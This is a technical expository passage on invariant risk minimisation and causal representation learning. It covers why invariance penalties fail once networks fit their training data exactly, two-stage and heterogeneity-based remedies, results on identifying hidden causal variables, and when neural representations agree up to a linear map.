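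With unlimited data, the same penalty can work well. In the earlier chain X₁ → Y → X₂, only the noise in X₂ differs between the first two environments. The predictor X₁ has a derivative of zero in both, because its errors are uncorrelated with X₁. The predictor 0.6·X₂ has derivatives of −0.12 and 0.24, so IRMv1 penalises it. But with a finite sample, a flexible network could start from either predictor and memorise the remaining error of each training example, and its penalty would be zero in both cases.

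Other penalties have the same weakness. One alternative to IRMv1 penalises the variance of the loss across environments, and this variance is zero if every loss is zero. FAIR's second network searches for structure in the residuals, which are all zero when the fit is exact.

Arjovsky and colleagues had hoped that invariance could help against over-parameterisation. Their paper ends with an imagined conversation between two students who suggest this. The students' example has n training examples, n causal inputs and n spurious ones. But with n causal inputs, a linear model can generally fit the outcomes exactly whatever weights it gives the spurious inputs, and IRMv1's penalty is zero for all of these fits.

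### The same problem in classification

Classifiers usually minimise a logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the network's score for an example, counted as positive if it favours the correct label. This loss is never exactly zero, so the penalty isn't either, but the penalty shrinks quickly as the scores grow. It is about 0.07 if every example has m = 1, 0.001 if every example has m = 5, and 0.0000002 if every example has m = 10. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its scores can make the penalty negligible.

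*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) gives a general bound for smooth losses. If the total training loss is at most δ, the penalty in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L measures how quickly the derivative changes with w. L can grow with the network's scores. For the logistic loss, L grows at most with the square of the scores, but the loss falls exponentially if all the scores grow together, so the bound still goes to zero.

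### Failures that remain with unlimited data

The penalty vanishes because finite data do not fully determine a function. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) found different failures that occur even when the distribution in every training environment is known exactly.

In their model, a label y is 1 or −1. Some features have the same relation to y in every environment, while dₑ environmental features have means that depend on both y and the environment. If the observations are a linear function of these features, minimizing the ideal IRM objective gives the best invariant predictor only if there are more than dₑ training environments. With dₑ or fewer, some predictor that uses environmental features satisfies the invariance constraint and has a lower loss than the best invariant predictor.

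Suppose two environmental features each have independent noise of variance 1. For y = 1, their means are 1 and 2 in the first environment and 2 and 1 in the second, and for y = −1 the signs are reversed. For y = 1, their sum has mean 3 in both environments, so the best classifier based on the sum is the same in both, and it is right 98 per cent of the time. If the only invariant feature has mean 1 for y = 1, mean −1 for y = −1 and variance 1, a classifier based on it is right 84 per cent of the time, so IRM selects the sum. In a new environment where the means for y = 1 are −1 and −2, the accuracy of the sum-based classifier falls to 2 per cent.

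A method that can only keep or drop whole features would reject both environmental features, because their coefficients change between environments. IRM can also combine features, which it needs to do for photographs, but this lets it construct combinations that are invariant by coincidence. A third environment would generally rule out this sum, but photographs may have far more environmental features than there are environments available.

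For nonlinear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features in the regions containing nearly all the training examples and behaves like an ordinarily trained classifier everywhere else. Its IRMv1 penalty is exponentially small in dₑ, and telling it apart from the truly invariant predictor could take exponentially many examples. In a sufficiently different environment where the spurious relations reverse, it is wrong on almost every example.

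### When the ideal objective is optimal

Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a positive result for the two-level objective. They consider every environment in which the outcome has a fixed distribution given certain stable inputs, and they measure a predictor by its loss in the worst of these environments. The solution of the two-level objective minimises this worst-case loss under the following conditions:

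- Every representation that is invariant across the training environments is also invariant across all the others.
- The training environments together cover all possible values of the stable inputs.
- The representation has more dimensions than the stable inputs.
- For a numerical outcome, its probability density given the stable inputs is continuous. For a label, at least two values are possible whatever the stable inputs are.

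The sum in the previous example violates the first condition, which is by far the most demanding. Toyota and Fukumizu do not know which training environments would guarantee this condition in their general setting. They also assume exact distributions, continuous functions and a perfect solution to the two-level problem, so their theorem doesn't cover the IRMv1 penalty or a network that has memorised a finite sample.

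### Malign overfitting

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove in *Malign Overfitting* that in some settings no penalty can help, because every method that interpolates with a margin fails.

They study linear classifiers in two environments. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and an example is a vector with d entries:

x = y·μ_c + θ·y·μ_s + noise.

The core signal μ_c is the same in every environment. The spurious signal μ_s is perpendicular to μ_c and is multiplied by a factor θ. This factor varies by environment and lies between −1 and 1. The noise is normal with variance σ² in every direction. A classifier w predicts the sign of w·x, and its robust error is its highest error rate over all values of θ.

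Any classifier could fit the training data if it were allowed exceptions for individual examples. To exclude such cases, Wald and colleagues require every training example to lie on the correct side of the boundary and at least a certain distance, called the margin, from it. They express the margin as a multiple γ of σ√d, where σ√d is roughly the length of a typical example.

Let N₁ and N₂ be the numbers of examples in the two environments, both above 65, and let N be their total. The first environment has θ₁ = 1, and θ₂ must not be too far below zero. For any γ up to 1/(4√N), there are signal strengths, a noise level and a dimension d for which three statements hold together, each with probability at least 99 per cent:

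1. A method that doesn't interpolate finds a classifier whose robust error is below any level chosen in advance.
2. Interpolation is easy, because simply averaging y·x over all the examples gives a classifier that fits them with a margin above 1/(4√N).
3. If μ_c and μ_s point in random directions, any classifier learned from the data that fits them with margin γ has a robust error of at least one half.

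### Why fitting the examples brings in the spurious signal

The proof of the third statement compares how strongly w responds to the two signals.

1. The error at θ depends on w·μ_c + θ·(w·μ_s). If w responds at least as strongly to μ_s as to μ_c, some negative θ makes this sum zero, and the classifier then does no better than a coin flip.
2. Any classifier is a weighted sum of the training examples plus a part at right angles to all of them. The data contain no information about how the second part lines up with μ_c or μ_s, so in a very high dimension it almost certainly has little effect on either response.
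3. The noise in different examples is almost at right angles, so fitting one example does little to fit the others. To fit all the examples from the first environment with a margin, the classifier has to give them a substantial positive total weight.
4. That weight adds the spurious signal along with the core one. If the spurious signal is sufficiently stronger, the response to μ_s is the larger of the two.

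For example, suppose 800 examples have θ₁ = 1, 100 have θ₂ = 0, μ_c has length 1 and μ_s has length 2. If all examples have equal weight, their sum contains 900 copies of μ_c and 800 of μ_s. Apart from noise, the response is 900 × 1² = 900 to μ_c and 800 × 2² = 3,200 to μ_s. The error reaches one half at θ = −0.28 and is higher for smaller θ.

The vector μ_c is an invariant classifier because it ignores the spurious signal. If its error rate is below 1/(100N), it also classifies all N training examples correctly with a probability of more than 99 per cent. But the learner doesn't know μ_c and can infer only part of its direction from the examples. Many other vectors fit the data with a similar or larger margin, and no method can reliably identify which is invariant. The theorem needs random directions because, if μ_c were the same in every problem, a learner could return it without looking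 at the data.

The restriction on θ₂ also matters because if the environments are the same size and θ₂ = −1, the spurious signals cancel in the plain average, which can then both interpolate and be robust. With environments of equal size and the largest margin the theorem covers, the theorem applies only when θ₂ is above about −0.01. If the second environment has 100 examples, the first needs about 461,000 for the theorem to cover every θ₂. The theorem is therefore strongest when one environment is rare or when the spurious relation weakens without reversing. Wald and colleagues expect similar results for nonlinear classifiers but leave the proof to future work.

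### A two-stage method that succeeds

The method in the first statement applies the invariance constraint to data that it hasn't already fitted, much as cross-fitting computes residuals on new people. It has three steps:

1. Split each environment's data in half.
2. With the first halves, compute a separate classifier for each environment, w₁ and w₂, by averaging y·x.
3. With the second halves, choose two numbers v₁ and v₂ and return v₁w₁ + v₂w₂. The combined classifier should favour the correct labels as strongly as possible, but its average score for examples with y = 1 must be the same in both environments.

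The last step chooses only two numbers, so it can't satisfy the constraint by memorising examples. Suppose θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0.5. Apart from noise, w₁ is μ_c + μ_s and w₂ is μ_c + 0.5μ_s. The average scores are equal only if the spurious signals cancel, as they do in w₂ − 0.5w₁ = 0.5μ_c. This combination gives negative weight to the examples used to learn w₁, so in the theorem's setting the classifier gets many of them wrong, although it does well on new examples.

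The two environments have to differ for this to work. If θ₁ and θ₂ were equal, every combination would satisfy the constraint.

### Simulations and pictures of birds

Wald and colleagues simulated the case with 800 and 100 examples and increased the dimension d. They compared ordinary training with IRMv1 and four other methods meant to improve robustness. In low dimensions, these methods had a clearly lower robust error than ordinary training. As d grew, they all began to fit the training data perfectly and their advantage shrank, with IRMv1 becoming almost identical to ordinary training. The two-stage method never fit the training data perfectly, and it learned robust classifiers in high dimensions.

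Another experiment used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of water or land, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. The classifiers were linear models on random features computed from a fixed image network, and a penalty was meant to equalise the rate of missed positives between the two backgrounds. When a single classifier was trained on all the data, the penalty reduced the gap only with fewer than about 1,000 features. Beyond that point, the classifier fitted its training data perfectly and the penalty stopped working. In the two-stage method, the penalty reduced the gap by an average of 20 per cent regardless of the number of features.

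The improvement is modest and probably came from the second stage having only two numbers to adjust. It can't have come from held-out data, because this version also used the full training set in both stages.

### Training on one environment at a time

Training without any penalty can sometimes find the invariant part of a relation. Xu, Gu and Fang (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance*, study matrix sensing, where a learner has to estimate a d × d matrix from weighted sums of its entries. In environment e, the data satisfy

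y = ⟨X, A*⟩ + ⟨X, A⁽ᵉ⁾⟩,

where ⟨X, A⟩ multiplies matching entries of X and A and adds up the results. A* is the same in every environment, and A⁽ᵉ⁾ varies. The model estimates the total as UUᵀ, where U is a d × d matrix of weights that starts close to zero. This is equivalent to a network with one hidden layer that squares its weighted sums, if each X is built from an input vector x as xxᵀ.

Each training step uses m examples from a single environment:

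U ← U − (η/m)·Σ(⟨Xᵢ, UUᵀ⟩ − yᵢ)·Xᵢ·U,

where η is the step size. If the measurements are well spread, this is approximately

U ← U + η·(A* + A⁽ᵉ⁾ − UUᵀ)·U.

While U is small, the last term in the bracket hardly matters. Each step then multiplies the invariant part of U by 1 + η if A* has strength 1, and the varying part by 1 + ηs, where s is the strength of A⁽ᵉ⁾ in that environment.

Suppose η = 0.05 and s is 9 in one environment and −7 in the other, which averages to 1. After one step in each environment, the invariant part grows by a factor of 1.05² = 1.10, while the varying part shrinks to 1.45 × 0.65 = 0.94 of its original size. If each batch mixes both environments equally, s is effectively 1 at every step, so both parts grow by a factor of 1.10 over two steps. The step size also has to be large for the varying part to shrink. With η = 0.005 and separate environments, it grows by a factor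 of 1.045 × 0.965 = 1.008.

Xu and colleagues prove that environment-by-environment training recovers A* under these main conditions:

- A* and the varying matrices have low rank and occupy almost perpendicular subspaces.
- The strength of the varying signal differs a lot between environments, compared with its average.
- The step size lies within a certain range, and training stops after a number of steps proportional to log(1/α)/η, where α is the initial size of the weights.

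For fixed ranks and signal strengths, the error is then at most of order log(d)·√(d/m). Training on pooled batches instead yields A* plus the average of the varying matrices, and stopping early doesn't help in the case analysed.

The theorem permits no step size unless the varying signal is more than 1,500 times as strong as the invariant one in some environment. In simulations, training suppressed the varying signal at much lower strengths. With d = 100, η = 0.05 and strengths of 1 − M and 1 + M, this happened once M reached about 5. By the approximation above, the varying part still grows at M = 5, but only about 16-fold in the time the invariant part takes to grow a thousandfold. With M fixed, the varying signal disappeared for step sizes of 0.05 or more. In a separate comparison with d = 40, environment-by-environment training removed the varying signal, while pooled training learned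 both signals.

### Why the two results are compatible

Wald and colleagues show that a classifier can't be invariant if it fits all its training data with a margin. Xu and colleagues' method doesn't fit its training data. When UUᵀ is close to A*, the error on each example is still about ⟨X, A⁽ᵉ⁾⟩, which is large because the varying signal is strong. In both papers, then, the successful learners leave part of the training data unexplained.

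The simulations of Xu and colleagues don't show what would happen if the network could fit its data exactly. With d = 100, U has 10,000 weights, but UUᵀ is symmetric and has only 5,050 distinct entries, so the functional dimension is 5,050. Each batch had 8,000 examples. No setting of the weights could fit batches from two environments with different varying signals, so the training steps kept moving the weights in different directions. If a network could memorise both environments, its weights might eventually stop moving.

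### Do repaired penalties beat ordinary training?

Yoshida and Slavakis tried to make the IRMv1 penalty more robust. They square the derivative for each example before averaging, which makes the penalty at least as large as the original. One version of their method adds the variance of this penalty between environments. The other gives the most weight to the environment with the largest penalty and can give the rest negative weight, which simulates environments more extreme than any in the data.

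Neither change removes the basic problem. When a network trained with squared loss fits its data exactly, the residual is zero for every example. The residual times the prediction is therefore also zero for every example, and so are the new penalties. The penalties can still help before the network reaches an exact fit.

In a linear simulation with only ten weights, the new penalties reduced errors but still worked well only when the environments differed substantially. When the two environments were most alike, the better penalty had an average squared error of 1.01 on the causal coefficients, compared with 1.42 for IRMv1. The true coefficients were all 1, so estimating them all as zero would have given an error of 1.

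Yoshida and Slavakis also trained a ResNet-18 image network on four datasets. Two are coloured datasets in which colour is a spurious feature. The other two are PACS, which combines photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs. The table gives accuracy in test environments.

| Training method | Coloured digits | Coloured clothing | PACS | VLCS |
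|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.9% | 28.4% | 76.7% | 57.7% |
| IRMv1 | 64.7% | 74.3% | 75.5% | 58.4% |
| Variance version | 68.1% | 74.8% | 75.9% | 58.4% |
| Largest-penalty version | 66.8% | 73.5% | 72.7% | 59.0% |

On the coloured digits, IRMv1's training penalty fell almost to zero in the last 50 rounds, but its test accuracy was lower than that of the new versions, whose penalties stayed higher. A small training penalty is therefore a poor sign of invariance in a large network.

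The penalties help greatly on the two datasets built around a single spurious feature but make little difference on the other two. Yoshida and Slavakis also added their changes to two other variants of IRM, and none of the nine penalised methods they tested beat ordinary training on PACS. This agrees with a 2020 comparison by Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, which Yoshida and Slavakis cite as evidence that such methods often do no better than well-tuned ordinary training.

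## What can be recovered when the causal variables are hidden?

Invariant risk minimisation learns features from pixels, but those features only have to predict a label. Causal representation learning tries to recover the variables that produced the pixels and the causal graph that links them. Suppose a camera films a dimmer switch and the lamp it controls. The hidden variables are the dimmer's position, Z₁, and the lamp's brightness, Z₂, with Z₁ → Z₂. The data are the pixels X = g(Z), where g turns the two variables into an image. We don't know Z, its graph or g, but we usually assume that g is smooth and that X determines Z.

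### Independent variables and rotations

In the simplest case there are no arrows, and Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables. Define

Z₁′ = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2 and Z₂′ = (Z₂ − Z₁)/√2,

which is a rotation by 45 degrees. Both new variables have variance 1 and their covariance is zero, so they are also independent and standard normal. A function that undoes the rotation and then applies g produces the same pixels from the new variables, so no amount of data can tell the two models apart. The same is true of any other angle. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, point out that many generative networks assume normal hidden variables and therefore have this ambiguity.

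If g is linear and the variables are non-normal, this rotational ambiguity disappears. As in the earlier linear non-Gaussian example, the sum and difference of two independent uniform variables are dependent, so the same rotation would be detectable. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this dependence to recover the original variables up to their order and scale.

If g can be nonlinear, non-normality isn't enough to recover the variables. We can turn each of two independent uniform variables into a standard normal one, rotate the pair, and turn each result back into a uniform variable. The new variables are also independent, but each mixes the original two, and a different g produces the same pixels from them. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that nonlinear ICA is non-unique in general. They extended a 1952 construction by Georges Darmois, the same one that earlier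 gave a mechanism for either direction of an arrow. It lets almost any function of the data serve as one of the independent components. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) notes that the construction returns independent components even when the true variables are dependent.

Restricting g can help, but useful restrictions are hard to find. According to *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022), Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved that two variables are identifiable up to rotation if g preserves angles. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that if g also preserves lengths, it must be linear apart from a constant shift.

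### How environments remove the ambiguity

Suppose the variance of Z₁ is 4 in a second environment, while Z₂ still has variance 1. The covariance of Z₁′ and Z₂′ is then (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, which rules out the rotation if we require the hidden variables to be independent in every environment. An environment that doubles both variances would not rule it out, because the covariance would still be 0.

Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a proof for nonlinear g. They assume that the log-density of each hidden variable in environment e has the form bᵢ(zᵢ) + λₑᵢ·qᵢ(zᵢ), where only the number λₑᵢ depends on the environment.

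1. As in Montagna and Locatello's proof, subtracting the log-density of X in a base environment cancels the volume term. This leaves a weighted sum of the qᵢ(Zᵢ).
2. If two models fit every environment, their weighted sums are equal in each one. With n hidden variables and n + 1 sufficiently different environments, we can solve these equations, so the functions qᵢ(Zᵢ) of one model are linear combinations of those of the other.
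3. Linear ICA removes the remaining linear mixing, provided the variables are also independent when we pool the environments.

With this argument, we can recover qᵢ(Zᵢ) but not Zᵢ itself. For normal variables with mean zero and changing variances, qᵢ squares its input, so we can't use this argument to distinguish Zᵢ = 3 from Zᵢ = −3.

Any observed variable that changes the distributions, such as the country in an international study, can serve as the environment. Time series can also be enough, because the hidden variables must then also be independent of each other across time lags.

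### What remains ambiguous

When hidden variables cause one another, we can't require them to be independent. Researchers instead use data from environments in which something has intervened on the hidden variables. Their results differ in how much ambiguity remains. In the table, we assume Z₂ := 2Z₁ + U.

| Remaining ambiguity | A possible result | Causal questions with a unique answer |
|---|---|---|
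| Order and scale | 5Z₂ and −3Z₁ | The graph, and the size of effects in standard deviations |
| Order and a separate invertible distortion of each variable | Z₂³ and Z₁³ | The graph, and effects on ranks, up to reversal |
| Mixing with causes | Z₁ and Z₂ + Z₁ | The graph, but not the size or sign of effects |
| Mixing within a block | Z₁ + Z₂ and Z₁ − Z₂ | How the pair as a whole affects other blocks |

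Distorting each variable separately can reverse a comparison of averages. Suppose one dimmer setting always gives a brightness of 2, while an unreliable setting gives 0 or 3 with equal probability. Their average brightnesses are 2 and 1.5. After cubing, the averages are 8 and 13.5, so the unreliable setting now has the higher average. Cubing does not change the probability that the brightness exceeds its usual median.

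More is lost when a recovered variable can be mixed with its causes. If a method returns Z₂ − 2Z₁ as the second variable, the dimmer seems to have no effect on it in this environment, and if it returns Z₂ + Z₁, the effect is 3 instead of 2. The arrow from Z₁ to Z₂ can still be identifiable if the mechanism changes. For example, in an environment where Z₂ := 3Z₁ + U, Z₂ − 2Z₁ depends on Z₁.

A method that looks for the sparsest graph can rule out mixing some causes into the variables they affect. In the chain Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃, it would reject replacing Z₂ with Z₂ + Z₁ because that would require an extra arrow from Z₁ to Z₃. If Z₁ already caused Z₃ directly, the replacement would add no arrow and the ambiguity would remain. Researchers therefore define a surrounding parent of a variable as a direct cause that also directly causes all of that variable's direct effects. Z₃ has no effects, so its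 direct cause Z₂ is a surrounding parent.

Recovery by blocks is weaker still, but it is often more realistic, according to Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*. If the dimmer and the lamp form one block and a window blind forms another, we could learn whether the first block affects the second, but not whether the effect comes from the dimmer or the lamp.

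### Which data remove which ambiguity

A hard intervention cuts a variable off from its causes, like connecting the lamp to a separate power supply. A soft intervention, such as fitting a weaker bulb, changes the mechanism but still lets the causes influence the variable. Hard interventions can rule out mixing a variable with its causes. If Z₁ causes Z₂, a hard intervention on Z₂ makes it independent of Z₁, but Z₂ + Z₁ still depends on Z₁.

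*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares results for soft interventions. The table combines part of that comparison with two results for hard interventions, one by Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues and one from *Beyond identifiability*.

| Interventions | Targets | Function g | Hidden variables recovered up to | Graph |
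|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, several variables at once | Unknown | Linear | Order and scale | Complete |
| Hard, one variable at a time | Known to match across pairs of environments | General | Order and separate distortions | Complete |
| Soft, one variable at a time | Known to match across environments | General | Mixing with surrounding parents | Complete |
| Soft, one variable at a time | Unknown | Linear | Mixing with direct and indirect causes | Only which variables are direct or indirect causes of which |
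| Soft, several variables at once | Unknown | General | Mixing with surrounding parents, if noise is additive and normal | Complete |

Each result has further conditions. In the fourth row, nonlinear mechanisms can give a complete graph. "Known to match" means that we know which environments have the same target. Ng and colleagues prove that for interventions on one variable at a time, this is equivalent to knowing the targets themselves, apart from the variables' names, so it is a strong assumption to make about unobserved variables.

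In a fully linear setting, *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) proves that d environments can identify the graph of d hidden variables, and can identify the variables themselves up to mixing with their surrounding parents.

### A logarithmic number of environments

The method in *Beyond identifiability* needs far fewer environments than variables. It assumes that the mechanisms are linear and that the observed data are X = BZ, where Z contains the hidden variables and the matrix B has one column for each of them. Each intervention holds several hidden variables constant, and we don't know which.

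Suppose there are three pixels, and that Z₁ affects them in the proportions (1, 1, 0) and Z₂ in the proportions (0, 1, 1). If an environment holds Z₂ constant, the images vary only along (1, 1, 0), which is the first column of B. With more variables, the images in each environment vary within the subspace spanned by the columns of the free variables. The method has three steps:

1. Work out the unknown targets from the dimensions of the overlaps between these subspaces.
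2. For each variable, intersect the subspaces of all environments in which it was free. Only its own column remains.
3. Use B to compute the hidden variables, then find the graph by comparing their covariances under two noise settings without interventions. As in Montagna's proof with second derivatives, each noise term needs its own ratio of variances.

The second step works if, for every pair of variables, some environment holds the first constant but not the second, and another does the reverse. With 13 environments, we could target each variable in a different set of six environments. There are 1,716 such sets and none contains another, so this design would cover 1,000 variables. If each intervention had only one target, the number of environments would have to grow in proportion to the number of variables.

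The paper also bounds the errors from finite samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. With n observations, the average error in a column of B shrinks like 1/√n, whereas an earlier guarantee for interventions on single variables gave the slower rate n^(−1/4). The method recovers the exact graph with high probability if the weakest arrow is stronger than a multiple of d/√n, where d is the number of hidden variables. Doubling d therefore takes about four times as many observations for the same guarantee.

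These guarantees depend on exact linearity, which is implausible for photographs. They also require measurements without noise, because noise would make the data vary in every direction. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei, 2026) allows noisy measurements, but its method requires the graph and the intervention targets to be known and assumes that the columns of B are perpendicular.

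### General environments and nonlinear images

Ng and colleagues allow any smooth, invertible g. They also allow hard or soft interventions, which may have unknown targets and affect several variables at once. But they require the hidden mechanisms to have additive normal noise, or normal noise whose spread depends on the causes.

With additive noise, the proof starts by identifying a sink, a variable that causes no others, as Montagna and Locatello's method does. The log-density depends on a sink Zᵢ only through −(Zᵢ − f)²/(2σ²), where f is a function of the sink's causes. The second derivative of the log-density with respect to Zᵢ is therefore the constant −1/σ², and all further derivatives are zero. For other variables, this second derivative generally varies if their effects are nonlinear. After finding a sink and its causes, the method fixes that part of the graph and repeats the search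 among the remaining variables.

Since the variables are hidden, the environments must differ enough to determine all the relevant derivatives. For n hidden variables, the theorem needs at least

3n + 3E + T − 2S + 1

environments, where S is the number of sinks. E and T are the numbers of links and triangles in the graph after we drop the arrowheads and link any two variables with a common effect. Two variables with one arrow need 8 environments, a chain of ten needs 56, and ten variables with every possible arrow need 284. Montagna and Locatello needed only three environments for any graph, but they observed the variables and kept the mechanisms fixed.

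The published test of the theory used simulations with three hidden variables. In the chain Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃, the method recovered the graph and gave a clear one-to-one match for Z₁ and Z₂. The match for Z₃ was less clear, as the theorem predicts, because Z₃ can mix with Z₂. A revised version of the paper withdraws a claim to have recovered the variables more precisely than earlier work by Jikai Jin and Vasilis Syrgkanis. However, Jin and Syrgkanis's result for general g requires more knowledge of the targets.

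### Networks that agree up to a linear map

Ordinary networks also learn representations, but without causal assumptions. Roeder and colleagues study networks that compute a vector f(x) for each input x and a vector g(y) for each possible label y, where g is now part of the network. The probability of label y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Many classifiers have this form, and so do language models such as GPT-3, whose labels are the possible next words or word fragments.

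Suppose two networks with M-dimensional vectors give exactly the same probabilities. For any labels A and B, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is f(x)·(g(A) − g(B)), so it must be the same in both networks. Each pair of labels therefore gives one linear equation relating the two networks' values of f(x). If M pairs give independent equations, the two representations differ only by an invertible M × M matrix that is the same for every input. This requires at least M + 1 labels.

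The two networks can have different weights and even different architectures. The theorem covers only the last representation, before the final probabilities, so it doesn't conflict with the variety of internal circuits described earlier. If a linear formula can read a concept from one network's representation, another linear formula can read it from the other's. But the angle between two vectors can differ between the networks. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) turns the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart.

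The theorem compares networks only with each other. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) compares supervised classifiers with the causes of their data. Under its assumptions about how the data arise, the best representation in a sufficiently large network is a linear mixture of the hidden variables that matter for classification. Recovering the individual variables requires further assumptions.

### When predictions are only nearly equal

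Independently trained networks never give exactly equal probabilities. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee similar representations. In the paper's construction, one network's label vectors point in different directions, and each input's vector lies closest to the vector of its correct label. A second network assigns the same directions to the labels in a different order and moves the input vectors to match. If the label vectors are very long, both networks give the correct label a probability close to 1, so their predictions are almost identical, even though no linear map turns one network's input vectors into the other's.

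The paper found a similar effect in image classifiers trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset. Some performed about equally well but had substantially different representations. In simulations, wider networks learned more similar representations.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) shows that networks' representations are close to linearly related if their scores for all labels are close before conversion into probabilities. Close probabilities guarantee close scores only if no probability is too small. If every label has a probability of at least τ, the average squared distance between the scores is at most 4·(log τ)²/τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of the difference between predicted probabilities. With 50,000 labels, τ is at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million. Even with a divergence of one millionth,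 the bound allows an average squared distance of 23.

This matters when a small network is trained to imitate a large one. Small networks trained to match the large network's scores preserved its linearly readable concepts better than those trained to match its probabilities.

Real language models agree more closely than the worst case suggests. Nelson and colleagues found that a linear map aligned independently trained GPT-class models very well. Applying linear ICA to each model separately removed a substantial part of the linear ambiguity.

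### Is there a true representation?

Theorems about hidden variables usually assume true variables Z and establish how closely a method can recover them. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) object that the choice of Z is arbitrary. Suppose a causal model of Z₁ and Z₂ correctly predicts the effect of every action, and every action intervenes on only one of them. Then some causal model of Z₁³ and Z₂³ does too. Setting Z₁³ to 27 is as testable as setting Z₁ to 3, so the data can't show that one pair is more causal than the other. Two representations can also both give correct predictions when transforming each variable separately doesn't turn one into the other.

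This objection is mild by itself, because it treats the usual equivalence class much like a choice of units. But Jørgensen and colleagues also show that recovering Z up to this class doesn't guarantee correct predictions about new actions. Suppose people in the observed environments either turned the dimmer or changed the bulb, and a method recovered both variables perfectly. An electrician then sets the dimmer to 3 and also fits a weaker bulb. If any action that puts the dimmer at 3 counts as do(Z₁ = 3), the model predicts the wrong brightness.

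We would naturally answer that the electrician intervened on both variables, but if we count an action as do(Z₁ = 3) only when everything else behaves as the model predicts, no experiment can contradict the model. Under this circular rule, even a model with its arrows reversed would be valid if it fitted the observational data. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that any rule for matching actions to interventions is circular if it meets four natural requirements. To make testable predictions, we must give up one requirement, for example by counting only actions that affect a single variable according to a protocol fixed in advance.

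Some representations have no valid causal model under a given non-circular rule. Total cholesterol is a standard example. It combines types of cholesterol with different effects on heart disease, so two actions can raise the total equally but change the risk differently. A representation that is always zero makes no wrong predictions, so validity alone isn't enough. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore want researchers to state which properties a representation should have and then check whether every solution of the learning problem has them.

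Other recent papers take a similar view of the true variables. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats them as formal reference points for stating which distinctions the data can reveal. Identifiability then describes an equivalence class rather than a unique set of concepts. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* says that exact uniqueness is rarely the right goal and requires only that equivalent models preserve the meaning relevant to their use.

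People who hold these positions accept the first objection but don't answer the second, about new actions. Jørgensen and colleagues themselves suggest one answer, which is to assume that every possible action, not just every observed one, intervenes on a single variable. Recovery up to the usual class is then sufficient under their single-variable rule.

*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general condition under which two models that agree on observed environments also agree on new ones. It describes each environment by how it changes the log-density of the hidden variables relative to a baseline. Suppose two models agree on data from untreated cells, cells given drug A and cells given drug B. If the changes in log-density add up in both models when cells receive both drugs, the models must also agree about the combination. Without an assumption about how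 the drugs combine, the models could fit all three observed environments and still disagree about cells given both drugs.
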